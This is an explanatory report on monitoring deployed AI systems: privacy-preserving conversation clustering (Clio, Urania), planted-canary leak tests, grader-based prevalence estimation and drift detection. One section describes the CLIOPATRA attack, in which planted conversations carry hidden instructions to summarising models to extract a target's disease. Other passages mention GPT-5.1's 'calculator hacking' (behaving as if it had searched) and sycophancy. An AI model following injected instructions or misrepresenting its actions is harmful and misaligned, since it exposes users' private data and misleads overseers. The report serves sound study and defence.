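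To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 categories, while random guessing would get 5% right. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Real conversations change topic more than synthetic ones. When people checked summaries of 200 real chats, they judged 96% accurate, and most of the mistakes were in long conversations about several topics.

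### What Clio found for safety teams

Clio helped Anthropic's safety staff most with patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke the rules on its own, but staff traced them to a network of automated accounts producing spam and banned the network. Staff also used other clusters to find people reselling access to Claude.

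The team also ran Clio after Anthropic launched Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because the team knew it couldn't predict every misuse. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, which wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

These safety runs give users much less privacy than the research version, in which nobody reads the original conversations. Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small group of authorised staff can link the results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

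### Differential privacy and a worked count

Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests because Clio produces free text, to which they found it difficult to apply a formal guarantee. The strongest guarantee in common use is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Take a procedure $M$ with some randomness in it, and two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that are identical except that one has an extra record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

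$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is, the less the result can reveal. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the vet's conversation in the data as without it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that her conversation was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

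Suppose a shop reports 412 conversations about refunds, then reports 411 for the same day after the vet has deleted hers. Anyone who knows about the deletion now knows what she wrote about. The usual remedy is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If one person can change the count by at most $\Delta$, the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

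With $\varepsilon = 1$ and one conversation per person, the noise is typically about 1.4, so the shop might publish a count of 412 as 413 or 410. If each person may add twenty conversations, the noise rises to about 28. That is about 7% of a count of 412, nearly as large as a count of 30, and negligible for a count of 412,000. The shop must also enforce the limit by ignoring each customer's conversations after the twentieth, so it undercounts its heaviest users.

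The shop could keep the smaller noise and promise to protect each conversation instead of each person. For a customer with twenty conversations, the combined $\varepsilon$ would then be 20, which allows a ratio of nearly 500 million. A privacy claim therefore means little unless the operator states both $\varepsilon$ and the unit it protects.

### Urania, a version with a formal guarantee

Researchers at Google built a system with this guarantee, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe. It has five steps:

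1. A model summarises each conversation, and a second model turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private form of k-means finds the cluster centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, all from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise to the counts. One conversation can affect five counts, so the noise is five times as large as it would be for one keyword.
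5. Another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives only differentially private results, not conversations. Further processing of these results cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so it holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions. Clio's protection, by contrast, depends largely on models following their instructions. The keyword list must come from public data or a private procedure, since a rare word on it could identify someone.

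Descriptions built from 200 keywords lose detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code. The table shows the share of that baseline's topics that Urania recovered from a public collection of chats. Total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the values used for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

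| Setting (their names) | Total ε | Largest ratio allowed, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Baseline topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 8% |

At the strictest privacy setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at that setting, a ratio of 148 is a weak worst-case guarantee, so the operator loses a lot of detail for modest formal protection. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The baseline's description was "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

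A model acting as judge nevertheless chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that they are good, because the model gave both systems average scores below 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

Urania protects individual conversations, so its guarantee, like the shop's, weakens for frequent users. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes fixing this by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to real requests for pictures from Google's image model Nano Banana.

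### Planted secrets

An operator can test its summaries for leaks by planting secrets in the conversations and searching for them in the output. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and gave each a 60% chance of containing a *canary*, a made-up email address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase. He clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted so little.

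Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and ran a pattern-matching redactor over the descriptions. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. He didn't test the two defences separately, but the redactor seems to have prevented most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two clusters with canaries had been free of leaks before. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked without redaction.

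The redactor's patterns also included the canaries' own format, which gave it an unfair advantage. Clio's prompts ask for general descriptions without quotations, so the 50 out of 52 result shows the risk of a careless design but is weak evidence about Clio.

### An attack on Clio, and Anthropic's reply

None of Mehta's conversations were written to defeat the system. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when an outsider plants conversations that imitate a target's and carry hidden instructions for the summarising models. They attacked a local copy of Clio, with 100 synthetic medical chats as targets among 1,000 public ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

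When Clio ran on Claude models, the best attack correctly identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model guessing from the same three facts without Clio's output. When Clio ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, the attack succeeded for 81%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description appeared to reveal the disease, answered for 17% of targets in the Claude version and was right every time. Larger datasets made the attack harder. Among 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease for only 2% of targets, again without error.

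Across four model families, 163 descriptions revealed a person's disease, and Clio's auditing model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common facts. An auditor that sees only the description can't account for what a reader, such as the attacker or the vet's neighbour, already knows about the person.

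The minimum cluster size failed because an attacker can supply 49 of the 50 conversations in a cluster, which then meets the minimum but contains only one real person's conversation. Damien Desfontaines notes in *Research highlight*, a post on his privacy blog, that specialists have known of this weakness for decades. He also concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly and analysed only a sample.

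In August 2026 Anthropic published cluster descriptions from three studies by outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward", since the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance and the conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review.

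Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, could know the design beforehand, and that the audit didn't test for this. One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, also worked on Urania, a rival system, but their criticism of the audit is correct.

Sampling makes the attack much harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or 1 in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to plant about 20,000, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. The risk to a named individual among Claude's users is therefore probably small. A company that runs a Clio-like tool on all its traffic has no such protection, and neither does a study of a narrow subject that includes most of the relevant conversations.

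A formal privacy guarantee gave limited protection. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania that had the diseases on its keyword list, 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were right at $\varepsilon = 25$ with Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. At $\varepsilon = 50$, the figure was 65% with Claude models and 100% with Qwen. Both values of $\varepsilon$ are so large that the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless, and the benefit came from noise that sometimes put the wrong disease in a description.

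Any of these systems is still safer than releasing redacted transcripts. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) sometimes identified scientists in interviews that Anthropic had published, by matching details from the interviews to scientific papers.

### Studying the model's behaviour as well as its users

Clio began mainly as a way to see what people ask for, but a facet can also be a question about the model, such as whether it pushed back. For example, in one of the three outside studies, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford used about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 to compare Claude's behaviour with users' apparent feelings. According to early results in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed,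 and to engage more intellectually when it was eccentric.

These are correlations, and warm users may well prompt warm replies. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so a friendly exchange could have raised both scores. Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, and that nobody validated Clio's judgements of model behaviour or users' emotions in that work.

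The wording of the questions strongly affects the results. If a facet's question is what Claude did wrong, and "nothing" isn't offered as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every conversation. The cluster descriptions can then exaggerate the fault, for example by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", partly because Clio's own prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harm. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

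Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the chats. The outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked there gave misleading answers on the real data. An operator can check the answers better if staff are allowed to read a small sample of its chats.

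### What the approach suits and what it misses

Clio-like tools are most useful when many users do something that nobody thought to look for. For example, a list of known faults would not have included a ring of accounts writing search-engine spam. The tools are also good for helping staff decide where to look next after a launch, as long as they treat a cluster as a lead to investigate. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so cluster size is a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure that.

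Cluster summaries mostly miss rare behaviour. At the refund agent's rate of 2 wrong promises per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about five, too few to form their own cluster when the minimum size is 25. K-means would mix them in with thousands of ordinary refund requests, and the description would reflect the ordinary ones. Roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation can belong to only one cluster, so a serious problem in the second half of a chat about something else may not appear in the summaries.

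Small groups disappear for the same reason. If a model gives bad answers only in Faroese, the minimum size that protects the few Faroese speakers also hides their problem. The operator can lower the minimum, which weakens those speakers' privacy, or collect data until there are enough speakers to meet it, which delays finding the problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour absent and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. An operator worried about one user planning an attack needs a detector that checks every conversation, and someone with permission to read what it flags.

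## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs

To measure how common a behaviour is, an operator needs a fixed definition, a random sample of replies, a grader to label them, and an estimate of how often the grader is wrong. The grader is usually a language model with written instructions. The method works well for common behaviours but easily goes wrong for rare ones, which include most serious behaviours. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports that its graders found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.4.

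### Defining the behaviour and freezing the grader

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow. It has to decide whether "I'll ask about a refund" counts as a promise, and whether a promise still counts if the agent withdraws it two messages later. It must also choose whether to count replies or conversations. A customer who argues for thirty turns might get six promises, which would count as six bad replies but only one bad conversation. The rate depends just as much on the denominator. If 5% of the agent's replies concern refunds, 2 bad promises per 100,000 replies is the same as 40 per 100,000 replies about refunds.

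The grader's instructions should contain the definition, some borderline examples with correct answers, and any evidence the grader needs to judge a reply, here the refund policy. Some behaviours are hard to recognise from the reply alone. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), the graders normally saw the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before replying. Without it, the error in estimates of how often models conceal uncertainty roughly tripled, although the average error across all kinds of misalignment rose only slightly.

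The operator then freezes the grader by recording its instructions, settings and exact model version and changing none of them during the measurement. Otherwise a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. The image-sharing company Pinterest has used a model grader for over a year to measure what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company pins the grader's version where it can and retests the grader after every model update.

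### Checking the grader against human labels

To check the grader, people label a set of replies using the same definition, without seeing the grader's labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad replies that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. Overall accuracy is almost useless for a rare behaviour. If 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, a grader that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

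A random sample small enough for people to read will contain few bad replies or none, so researchers often choose a set with more of them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for signs that a chatbot's replies could harm users psychologically, took this approach. One person gave 2,959 labels on 644 replies, and the grader agreed with 92.4% of the labels. Agreement on individual risk factors ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%. As the paper points out, these figures describe the chosen replies, and agreement on ordinary traffic could be quite different. The researchers kept 30% of the human-labelled replies for a final test. A team that tunes and tests a grader on the same replies will overestimate its accuracy.

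### Correcting the count for the grader's mistakes

Let θ be the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The grader flags a share $s$ of the bad replies and, by mistake, a share $1-c$ of the acceptable ones. The total share it flags is therefore

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wanted to estimate how many people had a disease using a test that was sometimes wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

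In this hypothetical example, 10 in every 100,000 replies are bad, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The table shows the average results.

| | Bad replies | Acceptable replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 109 replies per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of its flags are right. The correction gets back to the right answer:

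$$\frac{0.00109 + 0.999 - 1}{0.9 + 0.999 - 1} \approx 0.0001$$

But the correction works only if the operator knows the specificity almost exactly. If the operator believes it is 99.89%, which is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the corrected rate is about −1 per 100,000, which is impossible. If the operator believes it is 99.91%, the corrected rate is 21 per 100,000, twice the true rate. An error in the sensitivity changes the result much less. If the operator puts it at 80%, the estimate rises only from 10 to about 11 per 100,000.

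To measure the grader's specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 380,000 acceptable replies. In that many random replies, they would find about 38 bad ones and could estimate the rate without a grader.

The correction is more useful for common behaviours. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 grader judged whether comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The second result gives a 95% Wilson interval for specificity of 91% to 99%. That uncertainty is tolerable if a third of all pairs are similar, but it is too large to measure a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies.

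The corrected rate needs an interval that accounts for both sampling error and uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. The reviewer study recalculated the rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the sensitivity and specificity, and reported the range of the middle 95% of results. It resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper resemble each other. An operator should resample whole conversations or users for the same reason.

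### When the model changes, so may the grader's errors

An operator can safely reuse human labels from one model for the next only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both models' replies. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using graders that marked two small models' answers to exam questions. He measured each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. This value is also the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's.

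When a corrected comparison of two models relied on grader validation from only one of them, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends validating the grader separately on each model's replies, at least until the results show that the grader's quality is stable. For the shop, this means labelling some of the new model's replies before concluding that an update has halved the number of wrong promises.

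### Reading what the grader flags

When a behaviour is rare, the most effective way to correct its measured rate is to check the flagged replies again. In a million replies, the hypothetical grader would flag about 1,090, of which 90 are truly bad. If authorised staff read all 1,090 and judge them correctly, they remove every false flag, so the grader's specificity no longer affects the result. They would report 9 confirmed cases per 100,000 replies, or 10 after dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% to account for the bad replies it missed.

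If nobody is allowed to read the replies, a second model can check the flagged ones, preferably a different model from the first grader and with more detailed instructions. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags and kept all the true ones, the count would fall from 109 to 14 per 100,000. But the same replies tend to mislead both graders, so the operator can't assume that their mistakes are independent.

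*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general way of combining a few human labels with many from a grader. People label a random sample that the grader has also labelled, and the operator subtracts the average difference from the grader's overall result. Suppose the grader calls 30% of all replies curt. In a random sample of 500, it calls 32% curt and people call 27% curt. The grader is 5 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 25%. In symbols, with $\hat{y}_j$ for the grader's label and $y_j$ for the human label (1 if the reply shows the behaviour, 0 if it doesn't) on each of $m$ replies,

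$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{y}_j - y_j)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to a poor grader. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the human-labelled set contains a different share of bad replies from the traffic, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Basic prediction-powered inference needs the human-labelled set to be a random sample of the same traffic. The choice therefore depends partly on how the operator picked the replies for people to label.

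Neither method helps much when the behaviour is very rare. The first four rows below use Chen and colleagues' formulas for the invented case, with unlimited grader labels assumed. The typical error is one standard error.

| Method | Replies people read | Typical error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 10,000 at random | 35 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10,000 at random | 32 |
| Human labels alone | 10,000 at random | 10 |
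| PPI++ | 10,000 at random | 9.6 |
| Checking every flag in a million replies | 1,090 flagged | 1 |

When the true rate is 10, only the last row gives a usable answer. The first two methods do worse than ignoring the grader because so many of its flags are false.

Checking flagged replies doesn't reveal the bad replies that the grader missed, about 10 in the million. To look for them, the operator can use a *stratified sample*, which means dividing the replies into groups by how suspicious they look and reading a larger share of the suspicious ones. Suppose the grader also scores each reply, and 20,000 unflagged replies score close to the threshold. Staff read 2,000 of those and 2,000 of the remaining 979,000. Each bad reply found in the first group counts as 10, because staff read one in ten, and each one found in the second group counts as about 490. If staff find one bad reply in the first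 group and none in the second, they add 10 to the 90 found among the flagged replies and get the correct estimate of 100 per million. Finding one in the second group as well would raise the estimate to about 590 per million.

Pinterest's system uses the same principle. It picks content for grading with a probability that rises with the number of views and with a risk score from another model, then weights each result by the inverse of that probability. For three kinds of forbidden content, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, making the risk score much worse widened the interval by 63% but barely changed the average estimate. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval, because a few results then had very large weights. When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest sends the violations that most influenced the result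 to human experts before accepting that the change is real.

### What zero sightings prove

Sometimes a check finds no bad replies in a sample. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent replies is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives θ ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. An operator who finds none in 100,000 replies can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 100,000. A service that sends a million replies a day could still produce 30 bad ones daily. If the check catches only 90% of bad replies, the limit rises to 3.3 per 100,000. Finding none is even weaker evidence about a behaviour whose trigger is so rare that the sample probably doesn't contain it.

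The rule of three also applies only if someone was looking for the behaviour. Williams and colleagues wanted an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour that nobody had yet defined. As part of a study in which new models answered recorded conversations, they ran an automated audit for new types of misalignment on about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's first weeks in ChatGPT. They assumed that the audit might miss a type that appeared only a few times but would always catch one that appeared ten times.

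They allowed a 5% chance of error for the whole audit and assumed that there were at most ten new types, which leaves 0.05/10 = 0.005 per type. The detection threshold is then the lowest rate at which a type has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If a type should appear μ times on average, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the condition

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!} \le 0.005$$

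The smallest μ that satisfies it is 20, or about 2.9 per 100,000 in a sample of 700,000. This is nearly seven times the rule-of-three limit for the same sample, because the audit requires ten sightings instead of one and the error allowance has to cover ten types.

The audit found no new type, so OpenAI could conclude that none occurred at or above that rate, provided ten sightings are enough for the audit to notice a type. In a retrospective test, the audit did find "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence for the assumption, since it is one fairly common behaviour. If the audit needed 50 sightings, the threshold would rise to 10 per 100,000.

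### People missing from the sample

These intervals and limits apply only to the traffic that the operator sampled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a service's traffic comes from users who let the operator analyse their conversations, and that 20 of every 100,000 of their replies are bad. The other 40% comes from users who refuse, and their rate is 50. The operator measures 20, but the true rate is

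$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 50 = 32$$

A larger sample only makes the operator more confident in the wrong number. The two groups could easily differ this much if, for example, people with medical or legal problems are more likely to refuse.

In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT data only from users who allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and traffic from the API and Codex. They therefore describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

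Operators can use metadata to correct part of the bias. If long conversations make up 10% of the sample but 20% of all traffic, the operator can count each of them double and reduce the weight of the short ones. This corrects only for differences that the metadata record, so the operator still can't tell whether the people who refused were asking about riskier things. If its promises to users permit it, the operator can do better by running the grader on everyone's replies in memory and keeping only the total count. Otherwise it should state which users the rate covers and what share of traffic they account for.

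### Published rates for sensitive conversations

The best-known figures on how often a behaviour occurs in production come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Most of them describe what users wrote rather than what the model did.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
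| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had mental health experts review them, and used automated detection to estimate the rates. The two columns aren't always comparable. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The categories also overlap, so adding up their rates would count some people twice.

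A rate of 0.01% of messages is 10 per 100,000, the same as in the invented case. At that rate, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% would need a specificity of 99.991% for half of its flags to be right. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a highly accurate test for a condition affecting one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the post doesn't include error rates for its detectors or confidence intervals, so readers can't correct the figures. The company calls them its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods and definitions develop.

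OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these areas. Judging whether a reply meets those standards is harder than detecting the topic. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. When experts disagree this often, it isn't possible to firmly establish that a grader has a specificity of 99.9% on such cases.

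*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic and academic co-authors, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest for several risks, from "none" to "severe". The most common severe risk, that Claude might distort a user's view of reality (for instance by confirming a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

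With a sample that large, random error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way, so the grading is the main source of uncertainty. The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. The second model came within one severity level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a "moderate" conversation graded "severe" as correct. If moderate cases greatly outnumber severe ones, misgrading a few in every hundred moderate conversations as severe could account for much of the 0.076%.

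The overall figure also doesn't show how much the rate varies by subject. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If more people began using Claude to write code, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

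## Noticing that inputs or behaviour have changed

A monitored rate may change because users are asking different things, the system is answering the same requests differently, or the grader is labelling the same answers differently. Only the second of these is a reason to suspect an update.

### Changes in what users ask

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant refuses 1% of coding requests and 5% of medical questions, and that coding makes up 80% of its traffic. Its overall refusal rate is

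$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.20 \times 5\% = 1.8\%$$

Then a hospital signs up, and coding falls to 60% of traffic:

$$0.60 \times 1\% + 0.40 \times 5\% = 2.6\%$$

Refusals have risen by almost half, although the assistant is no more likely to refuse either kind of request.

To remove this false signal, the operator holds the mix fixed. If $w_k$ is the share of category $k$ in a reference month and $r'_k$ is this month's refusal rate in that category, the adjusted rate is

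$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_k w_k\, r'_k$$

With the old shares of 80% and 20%, this month's adjusted rate is still 1.8%.

A changing mix of questions can also hide a real problem. If medical questions fall from 20% to 10% of traffic while their refusal rate rises from 5% to 9%, and the rate for other questions stays at 1%, the overall refusal rate stays at 1.8%. The rate adjusted to the original mix, however, rises to 2.6%. An operator should therefore plot both rates.

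The adjustment does not account for changes in inputs within a category. If medical users move from questions about headaches to questions about overdoses, refusals in that category may rise even if the model has not changed. Finer categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer conversations, so its refusal rate is noisier.

A change in inputs is usually called *data drift*. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes it from *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and the desired outputs. For example, if the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers may ask the same questions and get the same answers from the agent, but some of those answers will now be wrong. Comparing this month's text with last month's would not reveal these errors, so somebody has to tell the monitoring team about the new policy.

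### Changes in the grader

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an evaluator that may have changed. An experiment that used GPT-4o as its evaluator found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight runs with the same protocol and the same dated model name each found an effect of exactly zero. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros.

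To detect a change in the grader, an operator can keep a few hundred old replies and have the grader label them again every week. The replies haven't changed, so if their labels shift by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader has changed. Synthetic conversations are convenient for this because no retention limit forces the operator to delete them.

### Tests for comparing two periods

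Two samples of traffic always differ a little. A *two-sample test* estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ by at least as much as these do. The right test depends on the kind of data. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that the standard choices in commercial monitoring tools are the population stability index for categories and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measurements. The software libraries Evidently and alibi-detect provide both tests.

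The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the share of each category in the old period, $p_i$, with its share in the new one, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For the fall in coding from 80% to 60%, it is

$$(0.6-0.8)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + (0.4-0.2)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.058 + 0.139 = 0.197$$

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so this is a moderate change. But the rule ignores sample size. With ten categories and only 100 conversations in each period, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 on average.

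The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* suits single numbers, such as reply length or response time. For every length, it compares the share of replies at or below that length in the two periods, and uses the largest gap. If 40% of last month's replies had at most 100 words and 55% of this month's do, the gap at 100 words is 0.15. With 1,000 replies in each period, a largest gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

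Neither test works directly on embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. One option is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which needs a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores how similar two texts are. For old texts $x, x'$ and new texts $y, y'$, the squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ means the average over pairs. If nothing has changed, an old text resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. To find out how close is close enough, the operator pools the texts, deals them at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real split gives a larger value than 99% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This procedure is a *permutation test*.

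Another option is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and test it on texts it hasn't seen. If it can't beat 50% accuracy on equal numbers of each, it has found no difference. When its accuracy is higher, the texts it labels most confidently show where to look for the change, which MMD does less directly.

An operator should run these tests separately on users' requests and on the system's replies. If the replies to one category of request change but the requests in that category do not, this suggests that the system has changed.

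With enough data, trivial differences become statistically significant. If an assistant sends a million replies a day, a rise in refusals from 1.80% to 1.84% is significant at the 5% level, although it is only four more refusals in every 10,000 replies. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a million replies in each period, a gap of 0.002 between the two cumulative distributions is enough. The operator should therefore decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say half a percentage point, and raise an alarm only if the confidence interval for the change lies entirely beyond that threshold.

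### Probe prompts and live traffic

An operator can avoid the problem of a changing mix of inputs by asking the system the same questions repeatedly. These *probe prompts* contain no user data, so the operator can keep every reply indefinitely. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt that collected, daily and monthly, ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks.

| Event | Probe prompts run every hour | Samples of live traffic |
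|---|---|---|
| Users bring a new topic | Miss it | Show it |
| The model behind a name changes | Can show it within hours | Show it if common replies change, after adjusting for the mix |
| A fault affects 1% of requests | A single hourly prompt has a 21% chance of meeting it on a given day | A large sample contains many cases |
| Replies get worse after thirty turns | Miss it, unless a probe is that long | Show it if the sample keeps whole conversations |
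| The grader changes | The operator can regrade all the old replies | The old text may have expired |

Probes also stop being representative as users' habits change. The operator should add new ones from time to time but keep the old ones unchanged, because a rewritten probe's results can't be compared with its earlier ones.

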